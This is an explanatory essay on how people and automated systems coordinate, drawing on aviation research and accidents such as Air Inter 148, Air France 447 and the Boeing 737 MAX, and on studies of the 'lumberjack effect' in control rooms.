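# Can people and automated systems be made to coordinate well? The limits of human-machine teamwork

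## What would it mean for a person and a machine to coordinate well?

Automation is a machine doing a job that a person did or could do. On a modern airliner, it steers, climbs, descends and keeps to the planned route for most of the flight, while two pilots give it instructions, watch the results and take over when they have to. Power stations and paper mills divide work between people and machines in similar ways. This usually works well, but the people supervising the machines sometimes lose track of what the machines are doing. Pilots describing these moments tend to ask: What is it doing now? Why did it do that? How did I get into this mode? What will it do next?

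Later researchers trace the questions to Earl Wiener, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment). His *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) added to his list from what they heard from pilots and instructors. The people asking were trained professionals, and designers could often reply that the equipment had performed as designed. Woods and Sarter therefore treated these events as breakdowns in coordination between pilot and automation, rather than blaming the pilot or the amount of automation. The coordination gap is how far the coordination between people and an automated system falls short of what a task needs.

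### From flying to supervising

A pilot who programs a route and then watches the aircraft follow it is exercising supervisory control, in which the person sets the goals and the machine does the detailed work. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* summarises the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the supervisor's job into planning, teaching (which in a cockpit means programming the flight computer), monitoring, intervening and learning, very little of which is manual. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that the equipment was highly reliable and reduced the crew's physical work, but that it also required more planning and monitoring and made possible new and more serious kinds of error.

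Many of those errors involve modes. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input or situation. Caps lock, for example, changes what every letter key does. Flight-deck equipment can also change mode without a direct command from the pilot, based on earlier inputs, its internal logic and its sensor readings. A pilot who misses the change is then caught in an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Woods and Sarter noticed that crews usually discover their misunderstanding when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, rather than from the displays. By then, there may be little time to correct the problem.

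The pilot in that case lacked situation awareness, an operator's grasp of the present state of a system, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who has lost that grasp because a machine is running the process is "out of the loop". The phrase comes from control theory, as Norman (1989) explains in *The "Problem" of Automation*. A control loop has a target, a means of moving towards it, and feedback about the remaining error. A pilot flying by hand is part of the loop because she sees the nose drop, pulls back, and sees it rise. Once an autopilot makes the corrections, she no longer has to notice them. Norman borrows an example of the same change from a paper mill, where operators who used to walk the floor, smelling and hearing the process, now sit above it in a soundproof glass room.

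His starkest example is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

### How much of the task the machine does

"Automated" covers a lot of ground, so researchers need a way of expressing how automated a system is. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed the most widely used scheme. It divides a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot:

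| Stage | A cockpit example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Weather radar scans the sky ahead |
| Analysing information | A flight computer predicts the fuel left on arrival |
| Choosing an action | A collision-avoidance system displays an instruction to climb |
| Carrying out the action | An autopilot moves the control surfaces |

The amount of automation can also vary within a stage. A machine that helps choose an action might list the options, recommend one, act unless the operator objects, or act without the operator's input. The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does. It rises when a designer automates a stage more fully or extends automation from the information stages to deciding and acting.

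The scheme describes equipment well, but it does not necessarily predict what operators will do. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Parasuraman and his colleagues themselves observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and a scale of what the machine does cannot capture that change on its own.

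### Studying the pair

One response, proposed by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods in 1983, is to study the people and machines doing a task as one unit, a joint cognitive system. Woods showed what this adds in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) by critiquing an imaginary expert computer. The user types in the data, the computer offers a diagnosis, and the user accepts or rejects it. The builders test the computer and find it usually right. If users reject good advice, the builders conclude that the users have an acceptance problem.

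Testing the user and the computer separately would miss faults in how they work together. The user is reduced to entering data but must also catch the computer's mistakes, which takes expertise the user no longer practises. The user is also responsible for the outcome but has no say in how the computer reaches its answer. Woods expected such people to end up either rejecting everything the computer produced or never daring to overrule it. He quotes a real complaint about software for laying out circuits. The program finishes with five wires still unconnected and leaves them to the engineer, who doesn't know why it put anything where it did and has to think the whole problem through from the beginning. A test of the program alone would record an almost complete layout, even though the engineer still has most of the original job to do.

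Woods's computer consultant was hypothetical, so the example shows what could go wrong but not how often. He also drew on mathematical models of an alarm followed by a human decision. In those models, the person and alarm together can do much better or much worse than the alarm alone, depending on how readily the alarm sounds and how busy the person is. Even a sensitive detector loses much of its value as evidence if it tends to give false alarms.

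### What partners owe each other

If we treat the person and machine as a unit, the fullest account of how they should work together is *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), which builds on the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. Joint activity is work in which each party's actions depend on the other's and both intend to work together, so two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms don't qualify. The theory has four main parts, and a two-pilot crew illustrates all of them.

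Coordination depends on an agreement to work together, usually tacit, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each partner agrees to give up some immediate aims for the sake of the joint work, help repair misunderstandings, and warn the other before dropping out. For example, a first officer who can no longer handle a landing approach is obliged to tell the captain.

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. When a controller gives two pilots an altitude limit, both hear it and each knows that the other heard, so they can refer to it later in a couple of words. Partners lose common ground as circumstances change and they see different things, so a good crew keeps restoring it.

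Interpredictability is the ability of partners to anticipate each other's actions. Shared routines help because they make even silence informative. If a captain always acknowledges callouts, a missing reply is a warning. Norman describes a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which the captain had become incapacitated, but he rarely answered callouts anyway, so the first officer had no reason to find his silence odd.

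Directability is how easily one partner can redirect the other while the work is under way. For example, a captain asks for a slower descent and the first officer adjusts halfway through the manoeuvre.

An autopilot in the first officer's place does best on directability, because the pilot can dial in a new altitude or disconnect it. Even so, the pilots who spoke to Woods and Sarter found cockpit automation hard to redirect when time was short. One typical remark was that there must be "some way to get it to do what I want".

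The autopilot follows fixed rules, so it can seem more predictable than a person, but only to a pilot who knows those rules and the current mode. Interpredictability also requires the autopilot to anticipate the pilot, which it does not do.

Replacing a human teammate with a machine starts to cause problems when the work depends on common ground. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods in which pilots had programmed an approach with several altitude limits. A controller then moved them to the parallel runway. The limits still applied, as any human colleague would have understood, but the software deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood what had happened. The other 14 noticed at some point, but 12 of them could not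 recover before the aircraft broke the limits, so only two pilots kept to the clearance.

An autopilot has no equivalent of the Basic Compact. Norman imagines that the captain of that 747 had handed control to a first officer instead. The first officer would probably have remarked on having to hold the wheel further and further over. A thought experiment is weak evidence, but Norman also describes a real incident that fits. An autopilot was quietly correcting for a fuel leak in one wing, and the crew caught the leak because the second officer mentioned an odd gauge reading. Nobody had noticed that the control wheel was visibly turned to one side. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. So observability, meaning how well a person can see what a machine is doing and will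 do next, takes more than putting the information somewhere in the cockpit.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe people and machines as a team. William Clancey argued that real collaboration needs a partner with projects of its own, and that a machine is more accurately called an "assistant". Klein and colleagues accepted that machines cannot be full team members, and called the difference a "basic coordinative asymmetry". They still used the language of teamwork because it helps designers see what is missing, and Klein and others later used it to set out ten challenges in building automation that can be a team player.

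### Good compared with what?

We can measure how well a person and a machine coordinate only after choosing a standard to compare them against, even if we already know which ingredients are missing. Researchers use at least three such standards.

One standard for good coordination is a skilled human crew. It is vivid and produced most of the insights above, but real crews fall short of it. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. In another simulation, described by Klein and colleagues, a captain who suspected a fuel leak asked the first officer whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no because, although he was fighting to keep the wings level, he was succeeding. The crew took ten more minutes to establish that the leak was real. Klein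 and colleagues think some loss of common ground is inevitable in any team. They also warn against copying human habits for their own sake.

Woods set a different standard in 1985, that the pair should outperform either the person or the machine working alone. This standard is attractive because experimenters can test it directly, but it can mislead. A poor operator and a poor machine can do better together than either does alone and still crash. If the machine is excellent, the pair can do slightly worse than the machine alone and still be safe.

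The remaining yardstick is what the task demands, which is the one used in the definition of the coordination gap. Some tasks demand little coordination. Drivers on a motorway are strangers with no common plan, and they manage with brake lights, indicators and the rules of the road. A relay team passing a baton at full speed needs far more. Demands can also change during a task. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, in which people need more monitoring and communication as a situation becomes stranger or faster, just when they have the least attention to spare. A system might show no gap while an aircraft is cruising and a large one during a late change of runway.

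The altitude-limit experiment shows how much the choice of standard matters. The automation did worse than a competent human colleague would have, and the pilot and automation together failed the task, breaking the limits on 16 of 18 flights. We don't know whether they did worse than a pilot alone, because Klein and colleagues report no figures for pilots flying the same descent by hand.

### Three claims that need separating

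People who write about automation often conflate the claims that the gap exists, that it has persisted, and that design cannot close it. Each claim needs different evidence.

One good experiment is enough to show that the problem exists, and the altitude-limit study is a good experiment. One can accept its result without thinking automation was a bad idea. Norman noted that accident rates fell as automation spread, and *Advances in Aviation Psychology* (Taylor & Francis, 2017) judges its overall effect largely positive.

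It is hard to show that a coordination problem has persisted. Wiener and Curry asked in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) whether designers should automate everything they could. Almost forty years later, in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) still counted automation surprises as a significant safety concern. But aircraft, training and traffic had all changed by then, so the two papers could be describing different problems, or the same problem after it had become much rarer. A problem can also last because nobody does the work needed to fix it. Norman pointed out that a designer's job seems finished once the device works, since the device doesn't need to keep the crew informed in order to function. The training managers whom Woods and Sarter interviewed were under pressure to cut training time.

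The strongest claim is that design cannot close the gap. The gap's persistence alone does not support this, because designers may have tried the wrong things or made little effort. Norman rejected the claim outright in 1989. He thought the machines of his day had an awkward, middling level of intelligence and that making them either simpler or more intelligent would help, though he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the right kind of feedback in general. Klein and colleagues concluded only that designing human-machine teams "will always be difficult". An argument for impossibility would need another basis, perhaps Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, restated in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), that a more advanced control system makes its human operator more crucial. One machine that coordinated well on a demanding task would refute the impossibility claim for that task.

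## What goes wrong between pilots and cockpit automation?

Much of the trouble starts when a pilot slightly misunderstands the equipment. In 2004, Boeing researchers reported that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Some pilots in Boeing's research wrongly thought that the vertical navigation modes always took their altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. AeroSafety World (2008) gives this as an example of how hard it can be to anticipate the aircraft's path. A pilot can hold such a belief for years without harm because it makes no difference on most flights.

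### What Boeing 737 pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, looked for gaps of this kind among Boeing 737-300 pilots. They studied the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route and can fly it. Pilots instruct it by typing a whole plan into a keyboard unit, a page at a time, or by turning knobs on a separate control panel to set a single target, such as a new heading or altitude.

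Wiener had found that the automation still surprised roughly 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft. Sarter and Woods asked Boeing 737 pilots the same question and also asked them to describe what had happened. They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied.

The replies included 54 reports of trouble entering data. The airline was using three versions of the software at once, and an entry that worked in one could fail in another. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates and flies a climb or descent. In 28 reports, the equipment had changed mode without a command from the pilot, usually because the aircraft had reached a target or to keep it within a safe speed range.

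One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller held them at 29,000, and nobody changed the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots worked out why. They then started the descent themselves. The aircraft was well above the computer's calculated path by then, so the computer made it descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

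Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were presumably more likely to do so. The survey is therefore good evidence of what kinds of surprise happen, but not of how often they happen.

In a second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions a pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaves in an ordinary take-off and then have trouble applying that knowledge to an abandoned one.

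In the third study, an experiment, twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor playing both the other pilot and the controller. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, averaging about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training. The researchers filled the flight with situations that the survey and the training sessions had shown to be troublesome. In some cases the pilot had to act, and in others they asked him what he would do or what he expected to see.

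Routine work went well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The less routine tasks went much worse:

| Task | What the pilot needed to know | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will restore power unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 disconnected it at once |
| Predict the mode labels during take-off | Two labels matter, and they appear in turn | 5 named both |
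| Say when the go-around mode becomes available | It does so below 2,000 feet | 5 knew the height |
| Leave the approach mode close to landing | Only three methods work | 3 knew all of them, 7 knew none |

The usual drill for abandoning a take-off can fail when the automatic throttle is engaged. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engine levers towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots and lets go without disconnecting it, they move forward again while he is trying to stop. Sixteen of the pilots described closing the throttles, reversing the engines and braking, but didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Three of them remembered this step when asked. Of the four who got it right, one thought he was following standard procedure and didn't know what the step was for.

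To test what pilots noticed, the experimenters also cut the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, during the final approach. This made symbols disappear from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was missing, although they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six newer pilots at some point entered a target and then forgot to switch on a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots had also learned which equipment to avoid. At low altitude, 93% of them chose the simple knobs to follow a radio bearing, while 83% of the newer pilots chose to program the computer. But experienced pilots also had trouble with rarer situations, and some hadn't suspected it. One comment from the debriefings was "I never knew that I did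 not know this."

These figures are not failure rates for real flights, because the researchers chose events they expected to cause trouble, and for several answers pilots only described what they would do, with no emergency in progress. The experiment also had no comparison group flying a less automated aircraft. It does show that qualified pilots could do the everyday job while misunderstanding parts of the system they would need in an emergency. It also suggests that surveys underestimate the problem, since pilots can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't discovered.

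Australia's air safety investigation bureau, BASI, began its research into advanced technology aircraft because of similar problems: data entry errors, monitoring failures, wrongly selected modes and inappropriate handling of automated systems. In its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Phase 2 Interim Report* (1996), BASI judged that new technology had generally benefited safety and efficiency.

### What changed on the Airbus A320

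The A320, which entered service in 1988, automated more of the job. Its computers sit between the pilot's control stick and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. When the sensors and computers are working normally, they prevent the dangerous error of raising the nose so far that the wing stalls, meaning that it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

The same researchers then collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots and ran a full-mission simulation, in which crews fly a complete trip in a realistic cockpit. The altitude-limit experiment, with its runway change, was part of this second round. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft. The researchers also found more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They thought this was probably because the A320's systems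 did more on their own and affected one another more. Their inference is reasonable, but the 737 and A320 studies used different scenarios and pilots, so they don't isolate the effect of the design.

Sarter and Woods had explained in their earlier report why equipment that acts more independently would change the type of error people make. On a simple device, misunderstanding the mode does no damage until the person presses something. A system that can fly a long sequence by itself can go wrong while the pilot does nothing, so failing to act becomes an error too.

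They illustrated the problem with an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in "open descent", a mode that sets the engines to idle, holds the chosen speed by adjusting the nose, and ignores any altitude limits in the flight plan. A pilot could enter this mode in three ways:

- by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob;
- by pulling the speed knob while in another mode, called "expedite";
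- by choosing a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target.

Sarter and Woods thought the last of these contributed to the crash. They reasoned that the pilot didn't realise he was within the 200 feet, so he didn't expect his altitude selection to change the mode and may not have checked. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, which was too late with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods had no direct evidence of what the pilot was thinking, so that part of their account is a guess. Even if they were wrong about it, the rule made it easy to change the mode by accident, because the same action had different effects depending on a distance the pilot had no particular reason to watch.

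Manufacturers remove traps like this when they find them. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an A320 that was too high on its approach because of a late clearance. The automation changed mode by itself and used an unsuitable descent target. Airbus advised crews on how to prevent and recognise the problem, and started work on changes to the system. Such fixes make particular surprises less likely, but someone must first discover the combination of circumstances that causes each one.

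### Air Inter 148 and the number 33

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into high ground, killing 87 people. The plane had descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, when it should have come down at an angle of about 3.3 degrees.

The A320's control panel let a pilot specify a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. The two modes shared a knob and a display window, and a button switched between them. Johnson and Pritchett (1995) explain in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* that the original window showed both kinds of target as two digits with a sign, so "-33" could mean a descent at 3.3 degrees or at 3,300 feet per minute.

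The difference is easy to work out. An aircraft moving at 150 knots covers about 15,200 feet over the ground each minute. On a 3.3-degree slope it loses height at

15,200 × tan(3.3°) ≈ 880 feet a minute.

At 3,300 feet a minute, the aircraft descends nearly four times as fast as intended, on a slope of about 12 degrees. Johnson and Pritchett estimate that the crew had about 47 seconds between the mistake and the impact. In that time, the aircraft would have lost roughly 700 feet at the intended rate and about 2,600 feet at the faster one.

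Small letters beside the number on the panel identified the active mode, and the main flight displays showed it as well. The captain also had a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight information in front of the windscreen, but it did not show the mode. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew to the rapid descent.

Confusion between the two modes is a persuasive but unproven explanation for the crash. Johnson and Pritchett call it speculation. Adenot and Nehme, in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, list three hypotheses. In one, the captain forgot to change the mode before dialling 3.3. In another, he meant to use vertical speed but dialled 3.3 out of habit, because he had just used that figure in his approach briefing. That would be a slip over the number rather than a confusion about the mode. The French inquiry thought a crew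 mistake was the most likely cause but couldn't exclude a fault in the control panel.

Two earlier incidents make the mode explanation more plausible. According to Johnson and Pritchett, A320 crews at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 intended a three-degree descent, but the aircraft followed a vertical speed setting instead. At Gatwick the ground proximity warning sounded and the pilot broke off the approach. The San Diego crew noticed the problem after about ten seconds and landed visually.

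None of the explanations accounts for why two pilots failed to notice such a steep descent for most of a minute. To test this part of the accident, Johnson and Pritchett asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in a simulator, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. They told the pilots that the study was about head-up displays in poor visibility. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly chose vertical speed instead of angle.

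One of the 12 pilots spotted the problem immediately, and was the only one to identify the wrong mode. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took over only after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were roughly 500 feet above the ground, which Johnson and Pritchett judged too late to avoid a crash at that rate of descent. The other four flew into the ground. All 12 said the descent had confused and concerned them, and some tried to fix it by asking for air brakes or a shallower angle, without realising that the aircraft was no longer following an angle.

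None of the 12 pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display in service, so an experienced crew might have done better. The experimenters also designed the cover story to keep the pilots' attention on the view ahead. An experimenter made the wrong selection, so the study doesn't measure how often real pilots would make it. It does show that the descent is a poor warning of the mistake, even to a pilot who can see that something is wrong.

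Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds with four digits, so a pilot would now see -3300 where the old panel showed -33. The change improves observability because the two settings no longer look alike, but it still depends on the pilot looking at the panel.

### Air France 447

In the Strasbourg accident, the crew didn't stop the automation when they should have, and on Air France flight 447 the crew couldn't manage after the automation stopped.

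The flight, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was travelling from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting outside the cockpit, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and near storms.

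Woods and Sarter had described a "bumpy transfer of control" 11 years earlier. In their typical case, as on the China Airlines 747, the automation masks a growing problem and the crew takes over too late. On Air France 447, no problem had been building up, and the autopilot disconnected promptly with a clear alert. But the crew understood very little about why they now had control and had to find out while flying.

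The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning, with a synthetic voice calling "stall", sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots never acknowledged it aloud, and the nose stayed high.

Then the stall warning stopped, although the stall had deepened. The warning depended on vanes that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Vanes are unreliable in a very weak airflow, so the computers treated the readings as invalid when measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The aircraft was falling with its nose so high that measured airspeed had dropped below that limit.

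This reversed the feedback. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the readings became valid and the warning started again. If he pulled back, it could stop. A pilot relying on the warning would have thought that lowering the nose made things worse and pulling back made them better. We can't be certain that he reasoned this way, because he said nothing to confirm it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

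The two pilots also had trouble keeping track of each other. An A330's control sticks are not mechanically linked, so the pilot in the right-hand seat can pull back without the other stick moving. In an aircraft with linked controls, the other pilot would have felt or seen the movement.

The main argument against blaming the automation is that the crew could have avoided the accident at the start by using the trained response to unreliable airspeed, which was to set a known nose angle and engine power and wait. The blocked tubes cleared in under a minute. On this view, the accident was a failure of basic flying and training, and it was correct for the autopilot to disconnect when it no longer had good data.

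The handover may still have been badly designed. When an autopilot disconnects in cruise, the pilots have to fly by hand at high altitude, which they have rarely done because the autopilot normally does it. French investigators noted the lack of training for this. The stall warning's behaviour also made recovery harder, whoever was to blame for the stall.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in these accidents at least knew that the equipment existed, but Boeing added a function to the 737 MAX that most crews had never heard of. Two of the planes crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

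The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, which made the controls feel lighter than certification rules allowed. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. When the nose rose too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so crews could not avoid it by switching off the autopilot.

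The accidents followed the same sequence.

1. **A sensor failed.** The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, that vane read about 21 degrees too high.

2. **MCAS responded to the false reading.** It pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds, although the aircraft was flying normally. During development, Boeing had increased the stabiliser movement in each activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

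3. **The pilots corrected it, and it started again.** A pilot could interrupt MCAS and bring the nose back up with a switch on the control column. Five seconds later, if the vane still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

4. **Other warnings competed for attention.** The bad vane also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced disagreements between the speed and altitude displays. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause of the repeated dives.

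Before the first accident, the Lion Air crash, neither the pilots' manuals nor their training described MCAS. Boeing had intended an alert to appear when the two vanes disagreed, but the alert didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this before the crash, but the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found out only afterwards.

Boeing assumed in its safety case that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault, in which the stabiliser moves when it shouldn't, and begin to respond within about four seconds. They could then switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. US congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

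The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in 2019. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement without simulating the vane failure that could cause it. The pilots in those tests therefore did not have to deal with the shaking column and conflicting displays that a real crew would face at the same time.

Pilots could stop MCAS without knowing what it was. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. They didn't record this solution in the aircraft's log, so the next crew had to find it themselves, and failed. The safety margin was small if success took an extra pilot, though defenders of the original design can cite the earlier flight as evidence that ordinary procedures worked.

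The Ethiopian pilots had some information about MCAS from instructions Boeing issued after the first crash, and they did switch off the motor. They then had to adjust the tail by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressing on the tail made the wheel too hard to move. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again and they lost control. American and French investigators criticised the Ethiopian inquiry for saying too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power from its take-off setting. The criticism is partly fair, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to control. But the pilots were also dealing with the false stall warning, and a stall warning normally gives pilots no reason to reduce power.

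The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with these main changes:

| Change | Its effect |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if they disagree substantially | Prevents one bad vane from triggering it |
| MCAS activates once for each high reading | Prevents the repeated dives |
| A limit on stabiliser movement | Leaves the pilot enough control to raise the nose |
| A working alert when the vanes disagree | Tells pilots about a sensor fault |
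| New manuals and simulator training | Tells pilots what MCAS does and how to respond |

The last two changes improve coordination, because they give pilots information they should have had from the beginning. The first three mostly limit what the automation can do, and they account for most of the safety improvement. With both vanes connected, MCAS would probably have stayed off on both accident flights, and the crews would have faced an unpleasant sensor failure without having to struggle for control of the stabiliser.

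A designer can narrow a coordination gap by helping the partners work together better, or by changing the system so that they need to coordinate less. Boeing relied mainly on the second approach when it limited MCAS. That was sensible, but we still don't know whether a clear display of MCAS's activity would have saved the aircraft if its authority had stayed the same. Little was lost by limiting MCAS because the function was needed only in rare manoeuvres, whereas an autopilot with similar restrictions would lose much of its value.

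### How much danger do these failures cause?

Air travel got far safer as these problems became known. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The later period includes both MAX crashes. Automation was only one of many changes in those decades, along with better engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training, so we can't tell from the overall trend how many lives cockpit automation saved.

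Automation has clearly saved some flights. The Gatwick crew escaped from a mode error because another automatic device, the ground proximity warning, alerted them to it. A fair comparison has to count the accidents that automation prevents as well as the new ones it helps to cause, and prevented accidents leave much less evidence.

Small failures of coordination appear to be far more common than accidents. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* describes a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of about two mode confusions a year. For a pilot who makes 400 flights a year, that is about one confusion in 200 flights. The survey counts only the confusions that pilots noticed and remembered, so the figure may well be low. Almost all of these events must end harmlessly. According to Woods and Sarter, this is because pilots usually catch the problem in time, and because a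 serious accident also requires other things to go wrong, such as fatigue, an unusual situation or poor crew communication.

The accident record therefore does not measure the coordination gap. Two pilots can regularly misunderstand each other and the autopilot and still be very safe, provided that someone notices while there is enough height and time to correct the error.

Avi-Go cites a 2013 report on flight path management by a US working group of government and industry specialists, which estimated that automation surprise played a part in 23% of accidents. That estimate is compatible with the falling death rate. If surprises contributed to 10 of 100 accidents in one decade and 5 of 20 in the next, their share would rise from 10% to 25% while their number halved. The percentage also depends on which accidents the group studied. A group concerned with flight path management had good reason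 to choose cases where the flight path went wrong, so the 23% shouldn't be read as a share of all airline accidents.

The working group also concluded that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become serious, and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. A good safety record is therefore weaker evidence that the equipment is well designed, since some of the credit belongs to people who have learned its quirks. Surprises still happen. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's reports for April 2026 include one on an Embraer 190 whose autopilot turned towards terrain.

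If airlines rely on pilots to catch problems, they also need to keep them good at flying. At a conference reported on by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that airlines expect crews to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand but normally require them to use the automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. Woods told the same conference that researchers and officials had been raising concerns since 1996 about pilots losing their skills. *Cockpit Automation*, from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, recommends procedures flexible enough to let pilots fly without automation, or with only part of it, between simulator sessions. In 2022 the FAA also advised airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly manually.

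## Does more automation make failures harder to handle in control rooms?

People may also take over badly from machines in the control rooms of power stations and railways, where automation does much of the routine work.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call the general version of this worry the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls." *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares working automation to a standing tree.

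The usual explanation is that automation takes operators out of the loop, which matters little until the machine stops or makes a mistake. If so, a higher degree of automation should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also reduce operators' situation awareness and make them worse at handling failures.

If more automation makes failures harder to handle in real control rooms, designers have to weigh everyday efficiency against worse emergencies. If it doesn't, they may be leaving work to people for no good reason.

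### The evidence from 18 studies

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested these predictions by combining the results of 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) list the criteria for including a study in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each study had to vary the degree of automation of a task and measure how well people did the task. It also had to measure either their performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or their situation awareness before the failure. Some studies also reported workload.

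The combined results matched all four predictions. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, although the workload pattern was weaker. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

The studies had measured different things, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation and again by result. They treated results as tied if they didn't differ significantly. To compare the two rankings, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

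Suppose people try a task by hand, with some automation, and with a lot of automation. They do significantly better with either kind of automation than by hand, but about equally well with both. Two of the three possible pairs follow the predicted order, and the third is a tie on performance. The score is

tau = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

This method can combine response times with error counts, but it ignores the size of each effect. A one-second improvement can get the same score as a one-minute improvement. A small study may score 0 because automation made no difference, or because the study had too few participants to detect one. Jamieson and Skraaning say in their reply to Kaber that they have "lingering questions" about the method.

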